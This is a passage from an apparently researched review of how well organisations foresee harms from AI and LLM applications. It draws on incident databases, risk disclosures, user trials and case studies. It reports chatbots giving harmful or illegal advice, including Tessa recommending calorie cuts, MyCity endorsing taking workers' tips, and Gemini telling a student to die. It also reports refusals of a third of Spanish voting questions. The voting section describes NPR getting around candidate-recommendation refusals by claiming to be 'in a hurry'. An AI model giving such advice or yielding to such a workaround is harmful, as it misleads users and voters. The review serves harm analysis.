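The number of entries in the AI Incident Database is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The database has one entry for this scandal, but several for accidents involving the same models of self-driving car. Paeth and colleagues add that editors often cannot establish whether a harm would have happened without the AI system.

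Compulsory reporting would make the record less dependent on the press. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a non-profit's call for a US national database of AI incidents, similar to the federal systems for aviation and medical devices. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. For now, researchers mostly rely on incidents that journalists notice, which also affects methods based on past incidents, including RiskLens and the matrices that Saxena and colleagues derived from 774 cases.

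### Warnings on model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, its intended uses and its limitations. In July 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted 461,181 model cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found sections about risk in 64,116 of them (14%). About 85% of those cards had no substantive content in these sections, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained a real warning.

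Some of these warnings, such as one that a model "makes mistakes", were too vague to act on. Others were exact, such as one that a model has trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Rao and colleagues condensed the warnings into a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks, but they used all 37,401 warnings, including repeats, to compare developers' concerns with 869 entries in the AI Incident Database. They used GPT-4o to sort the warnings and incidents into seven kinds of harm. In a sample of 50 risks, its classifications matched human ones 84% of the time.

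| Kind of harm | Share of developers' warnings | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limitations of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 2% |

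Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure, which together accounted for about half of recorded incidents. They wrote much less about malicious use, although fraud, scams and manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

Academic researchers focused more on malicious use, which made up 17% of 967 risks collected from published frameworks. Social, economic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks but only 4% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues reasonably treat this gap as foresight rather than error, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

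They argue that developers neglect fraud because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict. Developers test how a model responds to inputs, but they may know little about who will use it or why. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". The warning is accurate, but it omits the harm, which begins when someone uses such a face to win a victim's trust.

Unpredictability only partly explains the difference between written risks and recorded incidents, because it was easy to foresee that criminals would use realistic videos for fraud. The mix of models on Hugging Face probably matters too. About 62% were language models, whose developers have little reason to warn about fake video, while the incidents include accidents with cars and warehouse robots.

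Copying also distorts the comparison. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, probably because people who adapt a model often reuse its card. Each distinct risk appears about 13 times on average, so the 44% for discrimination and toxic content partly reflects which cards people copied most. Rao and colleagues also did not match individual models with their own incidents, so the table would look the same even if the warnings about bias and the bias incidents involved entirely different models.

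A team planning an application should be able to do better than these developers because it knows who its users are and what they want. In the invented city, for example, a criminal could copy the council's chat window onto a fake website and ask residents for their bank details. The model's card wouldn't reveal this risk, but a benefits officer who has dealt with scams might think of it immediately.

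### Warnings to investors

Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and misleading statements can bring legal liability. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from the three databases. For 1,901 of these, they found securities filings made before and after the incident by a company that had provided or deployed the system. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder agreed closely with the models on samples of 100.

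In half of the 1,901 cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 45% it had disclosed the risk beforehand, and in 5% it did so only in the next filing. For example, Alphabet had warned of the relevant type of risk before a 2024 incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But it had given no such warning before changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

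Companies disclosed the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches. They did so for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the difference to the purpose of the filings. Companies report dangers to their own finances, and it is hard to sue over damage to public debate.

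The 2% is therefore weak evidence that companies failed to foresee these harms. An engineer could have described the danger in an internal review, and the company's lawyers could have decided that investors didn't need to know.

The 67% probably overstates foresight, though, because even a very general warning counted. To check the matches, two AI models read the warnings for 94 incidents whose type of risk the company had disclosed both before and after the incident. One model judged that the warning described the same kind of system or use in 46 cases, and the other in 51. Most of the other warnings were general, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as a match when its Bing chatbot made things up.

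A warning like that is too vague to show that the company foresaw the harm. If the 94 cases are typical, companies had specifically warned of the harm in only about 22% to 24% of the 1,901 cases. Tesla, whose filings describe crashes involving its driver-assistance system, made 26 of the 46 specific warnings.

Allmendinger and colleagues also tested how much of the match could be due to chance by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. After shuffling, companies still appeared to have disclosed 54% of system failures beforehand, compared with 62% in the real data, so much of their apparent foresight came from listing many risks. For social system harms, the figure was 1% in the real data and 29% after shuffling, a difference that chance cannot explain.

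Other checks changed the size of the gap but did not remove it. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, 42% of incidents remained undisclosed. When a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure, 26% were still undisclosed. At both levels, companies missed social system harms more often than system failures.

Disclosure has improved greatly since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with one exception.

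| Incidents | Undisclosed, earlier period | Undisclosed, later period |
|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination or toxic content that demeans a group | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Companies' own incidents do not seem to be the main reason they start disclosing AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company began disclosing a type of risk. Only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous 12 months, while 27% fell in the first quarter of 2024. Many companies apparently added warnings about AI at about the same time, so some of the improvement in disclosure may come from the spread of standard wording.

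Disclosure also varied by the company's role. Companies that only provided the system had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed it and 24% for those that only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. The gap is worrying because deployers usually know the most about the setting where the system is used. But the figures come from different companies and different incidents, so they don't establish that the role itself caused the gap.

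These findings also provide little information about scams. Misuse accounted for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because many reports of misuse name no company that provided or deployed the system.

Companies rarely record which risks have come true. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched the filings that companies made in the year after 307 incidents. The filings mentioned four incidents (1.3%) specifically and another three only through a related legal matter. For 278 (90.6%), they contained only general language about the same technology or type of harm. The exceptions mostly involved lawsuits, investigations or large losses, such as Zillow's charges of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-driven home-buying business. If a project team kept its risk list this way, the next team would not know which entries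 to take seriously.

### Failures around the model

Model cards and securities filings contain little about the staff and procedures around a particular application. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18, and records the most immediate failure in each.

Of the recorded incidents, 779 (59%) were attributed to how people deployed, governed or designed the system for its setting. Another 297 (22%) were attributed to misuse and 196 (15%) to failures of the model itself. The remaining 59 (4%) involved privacy and data handling.

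For example, Snap's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A reviewer could have seen this risk without a prototype, because Snap already knew that many of its users were young.

In another case, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classed this as a model failure, but they note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the armed response. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but a person checking the image might have stopped this one. Reviewing the alarm procedure before the school adopted the system could have revealed that it didn't require this check.

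Each incident has only one recorded failure, so the totals cannot show how often several things went wrong together. The totals also depend on judgement, as Snap's case shows. It counts as a deployment failure because the chatbot was unsuitable for its audience, but someone else might blame the model for what it wrote.

Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional because two coders' agreement on the type of failure, corrected for chance, was only 0.67. The coders had most difficulty telling neighbouring categories apart, such as breaking a social norm and breaking a regulation. Both belong to the deployment group, so the 59% figure for that group is probably more reliable than the figures for the categories within it.

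Press coverage also affects which incidents this collection includes. About a third involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation of children, which newspapers and courts take up quickly. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a companion chatbot may never appear in a report. The collection also includes robotaxis, toys and video recommendations, so its percentages are not estimates for LLM applications. They are still a good reason to review the plan for staff and procedures as carefully as the choice of model.

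### How accurate environmental predictions proved to be

Studies that start from incidents cannot count false alarms, because they leave out warnings about harms that never occurred. Environmental researchers have often started from the predictions in an assessment instead, then checked what happened after the developer built the project.

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents. They could check only 488 (56%), because the others were too vague, lacked data or depended on events that had not happened yet. Of the predictions they checked, 79% were accurate or nearly accurate, so only 383 of the original 865 (44%) were confirmed. However, they found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, which is a good result for early review.

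Audits elsewhere found forecasts to be less accurate. Among 239 forecasts from 29 US environmental impact statements, few were clearly wrong, but only 30% of the impacts were unambiguously close to the forecast. Almost as many forecasts counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. In Australia, testable numerical predictions were 44% accurate on average, and 33% accurate where the impact was worse than expected.

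These results are compatible, because the British audit mainly checked whether predictions were right, while the Australian one measured how close they were. Assessors may be good at naming a project's effects and much worse at estimating their size. Reviewers of a chatbot could easily have the same problem. For example, they could foresee that residents might type "eviction" to reach a person but misjudge how many would do it.

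There is reason to expect people reviewing AI applications to do worse. A quarry stays in one place, inspectors can measure its noise and dust, and similar quarries have operated for decades, whereas a chatbot's supplier may replace the model within months. There may also have been more than six unpredicted impacts, because people tend to monitor the effects they already expect.

Assessors predict benefits as well as harms. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited the economic benefits predicted for coal mines in British Columbia. The paper points out that such predictions influence whether a project goes ahead, but hardly anyone checks them later. If the invented city approves its chatbot because it is expected to reduce calls by 30%, the city should check that figure as carefully as the error rate.

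### Harms that leave no record

All 28 British projects had planning permission. If officials refused other projects because of the damage they predicted, nobody could later confirm those predictions. Incident databases also leave out applications that were never built, which can make a good review look bad.

In the earlier invented example, reviewers foresaw eight of ten harms, but the team prevented only two of those they foresaw. Eight harms then occurred, six of which the reviewers had foreseen, so a researcher who compared the incidents with the review would give it a score of 75%. If the team had prevented all eight foreseen harms, the only incidents would have been the two the reviewers missed. The same comparison would then give the review a score of 0%, although it had led the team to prevent 80% of the harms.

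Researchers could avoid part of this problem by starting from project reviews instead of incidents. Canadian federal departments publish their algorithmic impact assessments. An auditor could list the risks in each one, find out which safeguards the department built, and check for complaints and appeals a few years later. The auditor could also include systems that departments changed or abandoned because of an assessment. This would capture some of the successes that are missing from incident records, though the auditor would still have to estimate how much harm those systems would otherwise have done.

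## User trials and case reports of deployed applications

Every plan for an application contains guesses about its users, some of which researchers can test in trials. When a chatbot fails publicly, journalists or a court sometimes collect enough evidence to trace the failure to the original plan.

### When good answers don't reach the user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The trial tested whether people are better off when a model gives good answers, as teams planning an advice chatbot usually assume. The researchers preregistered it, publishing their analysis plan before they collected data.

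Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

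When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at judging urgency, which both groups tended to underestimate, and they were worse at identifying conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

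Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find where information was lost. The models each mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, on average about 26 percentage points lower than when they had the full scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in participants' final answers.

Some of the loss occurred because participants told the model too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited the model's likely replies.

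Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

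Tests without real users would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where people using them scored below 20%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulations also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A team that tested its plan only on simulated users would have overestimated how well real users would do and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

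The percentages are out of date, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and models have improved greatly since then. The symptoms were also invented, so participants lacked the fear and first-hand knowledge of someone who is ill. A newer model might do much better just by asking more questions.

More recent tests show progress, but they did not involve members of the public using the models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), GPT-5.5 and two other models answered many questions about breathing problems accurately and safely, although all three sometimes underrated the urgency. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (2026) found that both models generally did better on back pain when they had structured clinical information. This fits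 the finding that the result depends on what the model is told, which users decide when the chatbot is public.

The trial exposes a weakness in the invented city's plan to test a model on 200 past questions and have an officer mark the answers. Suppose residents leave out a fact that changes the answer in 20% of the 4,000 monthly questions about the rules, and the chatbot asks for it only half the time. It would give 400 answers a month that didn't fit the residents' circumstances, more than the 320 wrong answers the city already expected. An officer who saw only the conversations might mark most of the 400 as correct.

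The city could test for this before it builds anything. It could write descriptions of invented households and give them to volunteers, then have half the volunteers use an existing chatbot loaded with the city's rules and the other half use the website and telephone line. The trial would need to be large. If the true success rates were 33% and 47%, as in the medical example, a trial with 50 people in each group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference, compared with almost 90% for a trial with 250 in each group.

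### A trial in which the application helped

The city also considered having a model draft replies for its staff. A trial in education offers some support for this kind of design. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot with 900 tutors and 1,800 school pupils in the United States. The tool suggests to a human tutor what to say next during an online lesson.

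Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was nine points for pupils of lower-rated tutors, presumably because those tutors had the most to learn from the suggestions. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away the answer.

The tutors said some suggestions were unsuitable for the pupil's age. A tutor can ignore such a suggestion, but it might confuse a nine-year-old using the model alone. However, the trial had no group of pupils who used the model by themselves, so it cannot show how much the tutors' judgement contributed. The trial also differs from the invented city's call centre, where staff would be checking facts about the rules rather than deciding how to explain fractions.

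### Tessa: a prevention course that followed a helpline

Psychologists designed the chatbot Tessa to deliver a course on preventing eating disorders to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk but did not have a disorder. In their trial of Tessa, researchers screened participants and referred anyone who appeared to have a disorder to other help, including the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity.

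In a randomised trial with 700 women, those who used the original Tessa had slightly fewer concerns about their weight and shape after three and six months than those on a waiting list.

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team reviewed conversations between the chatbot, Tessa, and 2,409 users. The designers had written almost all of Tessa's replies in advance, but they could not foresee what users would say. At one point, Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies and then praised them for recognising such a moment. This praise looked harmless in the script, but it became dangerous when one user answered that she had felt best when she was underweight and could see her bones.

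The team replaced much of the praise with neutral replies. In the later months of the review, it found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of users' messages. Chan and colleagues still recommended reading conversations regularly, even after a program was finished, because any change could introduce new problems.

In 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the head of Cass said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, while the head of NEDA said the charity was never told and would not have approved it. NEDA said in Cheddar News' *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

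In spring 2023, NEDA closed its helpline and promoted the chatbot Tessa as a resource. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, according to NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA later said that it had made the two decisions separately and had not meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She sent screenshots to the charity, which took Tessa down less than a day later.

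Asking "Who is not your user?" would have revealed part of the danger. Many people who contact an eating-disorder helpline are likely to have a disorder already, and the researchers had excluded such people from the trial. NEDA could have noticed this mismatch without further testing when it decided to promote Tessa to helpline users. Asking who could change the software, and with whose approval, might also have prevented the dispute over the upgrade.

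Nobody reviewing the original script could have found the dieting advice, because Tessa could not yet generate it. But there were warnings before Maxwell's conversation. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. Cass said this wording was scripted and removed it, but the psychologists denied writing it. Cass also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable generated answer early in 2023, but NEDA's head did not know which incident Cass meant.

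Other researchers have since been more cautious. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment, which the researchers designed with people who had recovered and with health professionals. According to *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, those who commented on the chatbot liked how it dealt with safety and risk. Designing with these groups is a good way to find dangerous wording early, but Tessa's designers were also experts, and they still needed real conversations to find the misplaced praise.

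### Air Canada: two policies on one website

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. But the policy on the page it linked to allowed no reductions after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused the refund.

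In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It also rejected the argument that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the right policy through the chatbot's link, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

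This case may not be an example of a language model making things up, though people often cite it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out. An employee may have written the answer incorrectly, or the policy may have changed without anyone updating the chatbot.

In either case, a reviewer could have identified the risk before the chatbot was built by asking who would keep its answers consistent with the airline's policies. There is no public record of whether anyone at Air Canada asked this. In February 2023, an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

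Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the chatbot conversation to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the call covered whether a customer could apply after travelling. This is a problem for any plan that relies on staff to correct a chatbot's mistakes, because customers who believe they have the right answer have no reason to ask again.

### MyCity: advice that harmed people outside the conversation

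New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to give business owners trustworthy information from more than 2,000 city web pages. It told them they could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) partly shows how officials had thought about such risks.

Before journalists exposed the errors, the chatbot's page already carried a warning that it might produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content", but this was too general to count as foresight. Someone at the company that helped build the chatbot said that the small-business commissioner and his team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" He said they worked through concerns, but not to slow the project down.

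The commissioner also knew about the Air Canada case. At a public event in March 2024, he said that this "can't happen to government", because government could not risk losing people's trust. The Markup published its investigation on 29 March. By then the chatbot had been public for about five months, so his comment is not evidence of what officials knew before launch. It does show that an official can know the relevant precedent and still run a chatbot with the same weakness.

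The most serious problem was that wrong answers could harm people who never used the chatbot. Reviewers would probably have found this by asking the standard question of who might be affected. The chatbot's stated purpose was enough to show the risk, because business owners often ask what they may do to employees, customers and tenants. Reviewers would have needed a prototype to discover that the chatbot could not correctly state the minimum wage, but a simple test would have been enough, since that is one of the first things a business owner might ask.

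The chatbot also contradicted the later disclaimer against using its answers as professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered that it could. A designer who adds a warning beside the chat window should also include it in the model's instructions.

The chatbot was part of a much larger digital project, also called MyCity. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had spent $100 million on the whole project, managed it poorly and supervised its contracts badly. The chatbot has been offline since February 2026, but the city has not given up on AI. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the mayor faces calls both to expand and to restrict its use.

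### Voting answers in 2026

Companies did not design general-purpose chatbots mainly as voting guides, but people were bound to use them that way, so the organisation Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Some errors were minor, but 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

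Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Among answers to voting questions, one in three from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The services refused or otherwise failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a research organisation that studies disinformation, classed 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. That is higher than the 13.9% in the other study, but most of the difference comes from incomplete or unclear answers, which made up 16%. The share that was inaccurate or outdated was about 12%, close to the other study's figure.

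McQue (2026) covered the first study in the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five refused at first, but NPR got around most of the refusals by saying that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, four of the five gave lists of candidates to users who described themselves as liberal or conservative. A reviewer could have thought of this test by asking what happens when users are short of time. OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to get a particular response, and that most voters do not use ChatGPT this way.

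Anthropic objected because the researchers had done part of their work through the interface that developers use to build applications, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had checked Claude's answers through this interface against its answers on the web and found them comparable. The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right, but NPR reported that Anthropic had recently updated the instructions it gives Claude on its own website to improve how it handles requests for voting advice. An application built through the developer interface would not automatically receive those instructions.

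Anthropic's explanation is therefore more reassuring for people who use Claude's website than for a team building an application. If the invented city bought access to Claude through the developer interface, its residents would get the version that may lack some safeguards. The city would have to find out which safeguards were missing and add its own.

Companies had made the same point two years earlier. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported in 2024 that experts had judged about half of several models' election answers inaccurate. Two companies then pointed out that the testers had used the developer interface, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later.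 By 2026, both the errors and the possible effect of the interface were well known.

Results also varied by setting in a more encouraging test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories spread by foreign states and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse, but still challenged the stories most of the time.

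### When each harm could have been seen

Anyone who already knows what harm an application caused can find a review question that would have predicted it. It is therefore worth checking whether someone gave a warning before the harm became public, and how specific that warning was.

| Harm | When a reviewer could have seen it | Earlier warning on public record |
|---|---|---|
| NEDA promoted a prevention course to people who might already be ill | On paper | Researchers had excluded such people from the trial |
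| Tessa praised harmful answers | With real users | None, but the designers found and corrected it |
| Tessa generated dieting advice | After a later change | General advice from Chan and colleagues; a complaint about food advice in October 2022 |
| Air Canada's chatbot contradicted its fare policy | On paper | None |
| MyCity gave business owners illegal advice | On paper; a prototype would have confirmed it | Only a general notice that answers could be wrong |
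| Chatbots gave wrong or outdated voting information in 2026 | On paper | Expert tests in 2024 |
| People with a medical chatbot left out symptoms or overlooked good suggestions | The possibility on paper; the size only with real users | Studies in which doctors gained little from AI help |

By this stricter standard, the voting errors were the easiest to foresee, because experts had already published similar ones. The Air Canada case is much weaker evidence, because the question about keeping policies consistent seems obvious now but may have been one of many such questions at the time.

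Like studies of recorded incidents, these cases leave out false alarms, so they make such questions look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 councils launch benefits chatbots, every review lists wrong deadlines as a risk, and five of the chatbots cause scandals by giving them. Someone who studied only the scandals would see that the reviewers had predicted all five, but not that they had made the same prediction for the other 95 chatbots. Some of those 95 councils may have prevented the harm, some may never have been at risk, and others may have harmed residents without anyone noticing.

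Successes are also harder to find, because an organisation that fixes a problem before launch may not want to publicise it. Tessa is unusual because its designers published a paper describing the mistakes they had found and corrected. Without that paper, the public record of Tessa would be almost entirely about its later failure.

The cases are more useful for deciding what to plan for. The invented city can require its supplier to ask before changing how the chatbot produces answers, and it can set aside staff time to read what residents write. Tessa's reviewers needed at most 60 hours to read 52,129 user messages and the chatbot's replies. At that speed, the city could read all 20,000 monthly questions in about 23 hours. Answers about housing benefit would be longer, though, and an officer would need more time to check them against the rules.

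## What organisations do with the review

Tessa's designers could rewrite its script as soon as they noticed that it praised harmful answers. But in most organisations, one group looks for harm and another decides what to build, so a reviewer can correctly identify a problem without getting anything changed. Researchers have mostly studied this by interviewing people who work on AI. Governments have also begun to publish lists of their AI systems, which give some idea of how often governments complete an assessment and, much more rarely, of what happened next.

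### More reviews, but not much support for them

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, read 161 studies of people who build AI at companies, published up to August 2025. In the early studies, reviews depended on individuals who cared about the issues. Developers discovered bias by chance, or looked for it only after someone complained in public. Studies since 2023 describe more companies with written policies, specialised staff and regular tests. Five recent studies found teams considering bias or unequal effects while they were still formulating the problem. Nobody at CarCorp explicitly did this.

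More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. A similar number report that the people assigned to it lack the necessary training, and more than 100 report that the available guidelines and tools are too abstract to apply. Start-ups have particular trouble because they may recognise that they should check for bias but be struggling to stay in business.

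These are counts of papers rather than companies, and the same complaint may recur because researchers keep interviewing similar people. About 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in reporting progress. All nine have published studies of this kind, so they have an interest in reporting that the field needs more support.

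Only two of the 161 papers report a controlled experiment, while 106 relied on interviews. A reviewer can tell an interviewer that a manager ignored a warning, but can rarely establish how the product would have turned out if the manager had acted on it. Most of the studies also predate the current boom in LLM applications or do not focus on them.

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) examines how designers and developers decide to adopt, restrict or abandon a language model. It treats this as a decision about the model's place in people's work and who stays responsible, much like the invented city's choice between drafting for staff and answering residents directly. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) covers the gap between evaluating an LLM product and being able to act on the results. It draws on interviews with 19 researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff who build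 on existing models. They are well placed to describe evaluation, but few of them may have the power to cancel a product.

### Reviewers who arrive after the decision

Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, whose assessment form the 15 interns tried, also interviewed 25 researchers at 12 technology companies in 2023. The researchers invent techniques that other teams may turn into products, and many did not know whether or how that would happen. One described non-disclosure agreements between teams at the same company. Another had written a paper on the limitations of a model that describes images, but before the paper came out, the product team had built the model into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

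At least nine of the 25 had seen colleagues overlook advice about harm. One researcher described a team that put facial recognition into tools for the company's own workers despite the researchers' guidelines. The team reported to a manager outside the research division, so "they can basically ignore us", the researcher said.

Some reviewers never give the advice. A junior researcher worried that people, especially those under 18, would misuse a face-swapping program, but kept quiet because the manager was so excited about it. Another researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged people from raising concerns. A premortem might have helped the junior researcher speak up, but it would do little to help someone who expects to lose their job.

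Several researchers thought product teams should be responsible for preventing harm because those teams decide how to use the research. This is reasonable, but it is dangerous if the product team assumes that the researchers have already checked for potential harm.

Designers and users also often join projects late. Designers told Yildirim and colleagues that projects reached them with machine learning already chosen. Deng, Balayn and colleagues found that companies now consult users more than they did before 2022, but usually through a user researcher and after deciding on the main features.

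### Explaining a technical plan to the people who must question it

A reviewer who is brought in early still has to understand the plan. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes design sessions with four AI developers, two product managers and two interface designers. All eight thought someone with technical expertise should draft the plan, to keep it feasible. One said their product manager "often overestimates what the model can achieve". Five complained of inefficient communication between technical and other staff, and three said it was hard to turn a technical specification into choices a colleague could evaluate. Many of their project management tools left no room for discussing harm or took a long time to set up.

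Without the explanation, a reviewer can miss a serious problem. Suppose a developer in the invented city writes that the software will give the model the three most relevant passages from the benefit rules. A housing officer might not object, because the sentence sounds harmless. But if the developer explained that the model would see only those three passages, the officer could point out that the rules on lodgers are spread over eight pages.

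Wu and colleagues then built a web tool, also called AI LEGO, in which a developer describes the plan one stage at a time and teammates answer a question about each stage. A language model also plays people the system might affect and describes their concerns. The researchers tested the tool with six teams, each made up of a developer, a product manager and a designer. The managers and designers named an average of 5.6 harmful design choices with the full tool and 1.9 with a shared document containing a standard table of harms.

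Two of the researchers rated each harm without knowing which tool had produced it. They judged the harms found with AI LEGO to be somewhat more likely than those from the document, but no more severe. Before discussing their ratings, they agreed moderately about likelihood (a kappa of 0.53) and less about severity (0.30). They agreed much more than Farsight's raters did, although these two had worked on the project together.

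The plans came from real cases in the AI Incident Database, with the names removed, and the researchers chose participants who did not know the incidents. This design was well suited to testing foresight, but Wu and colleagues counted and rated the harms without checking them against what had happened.

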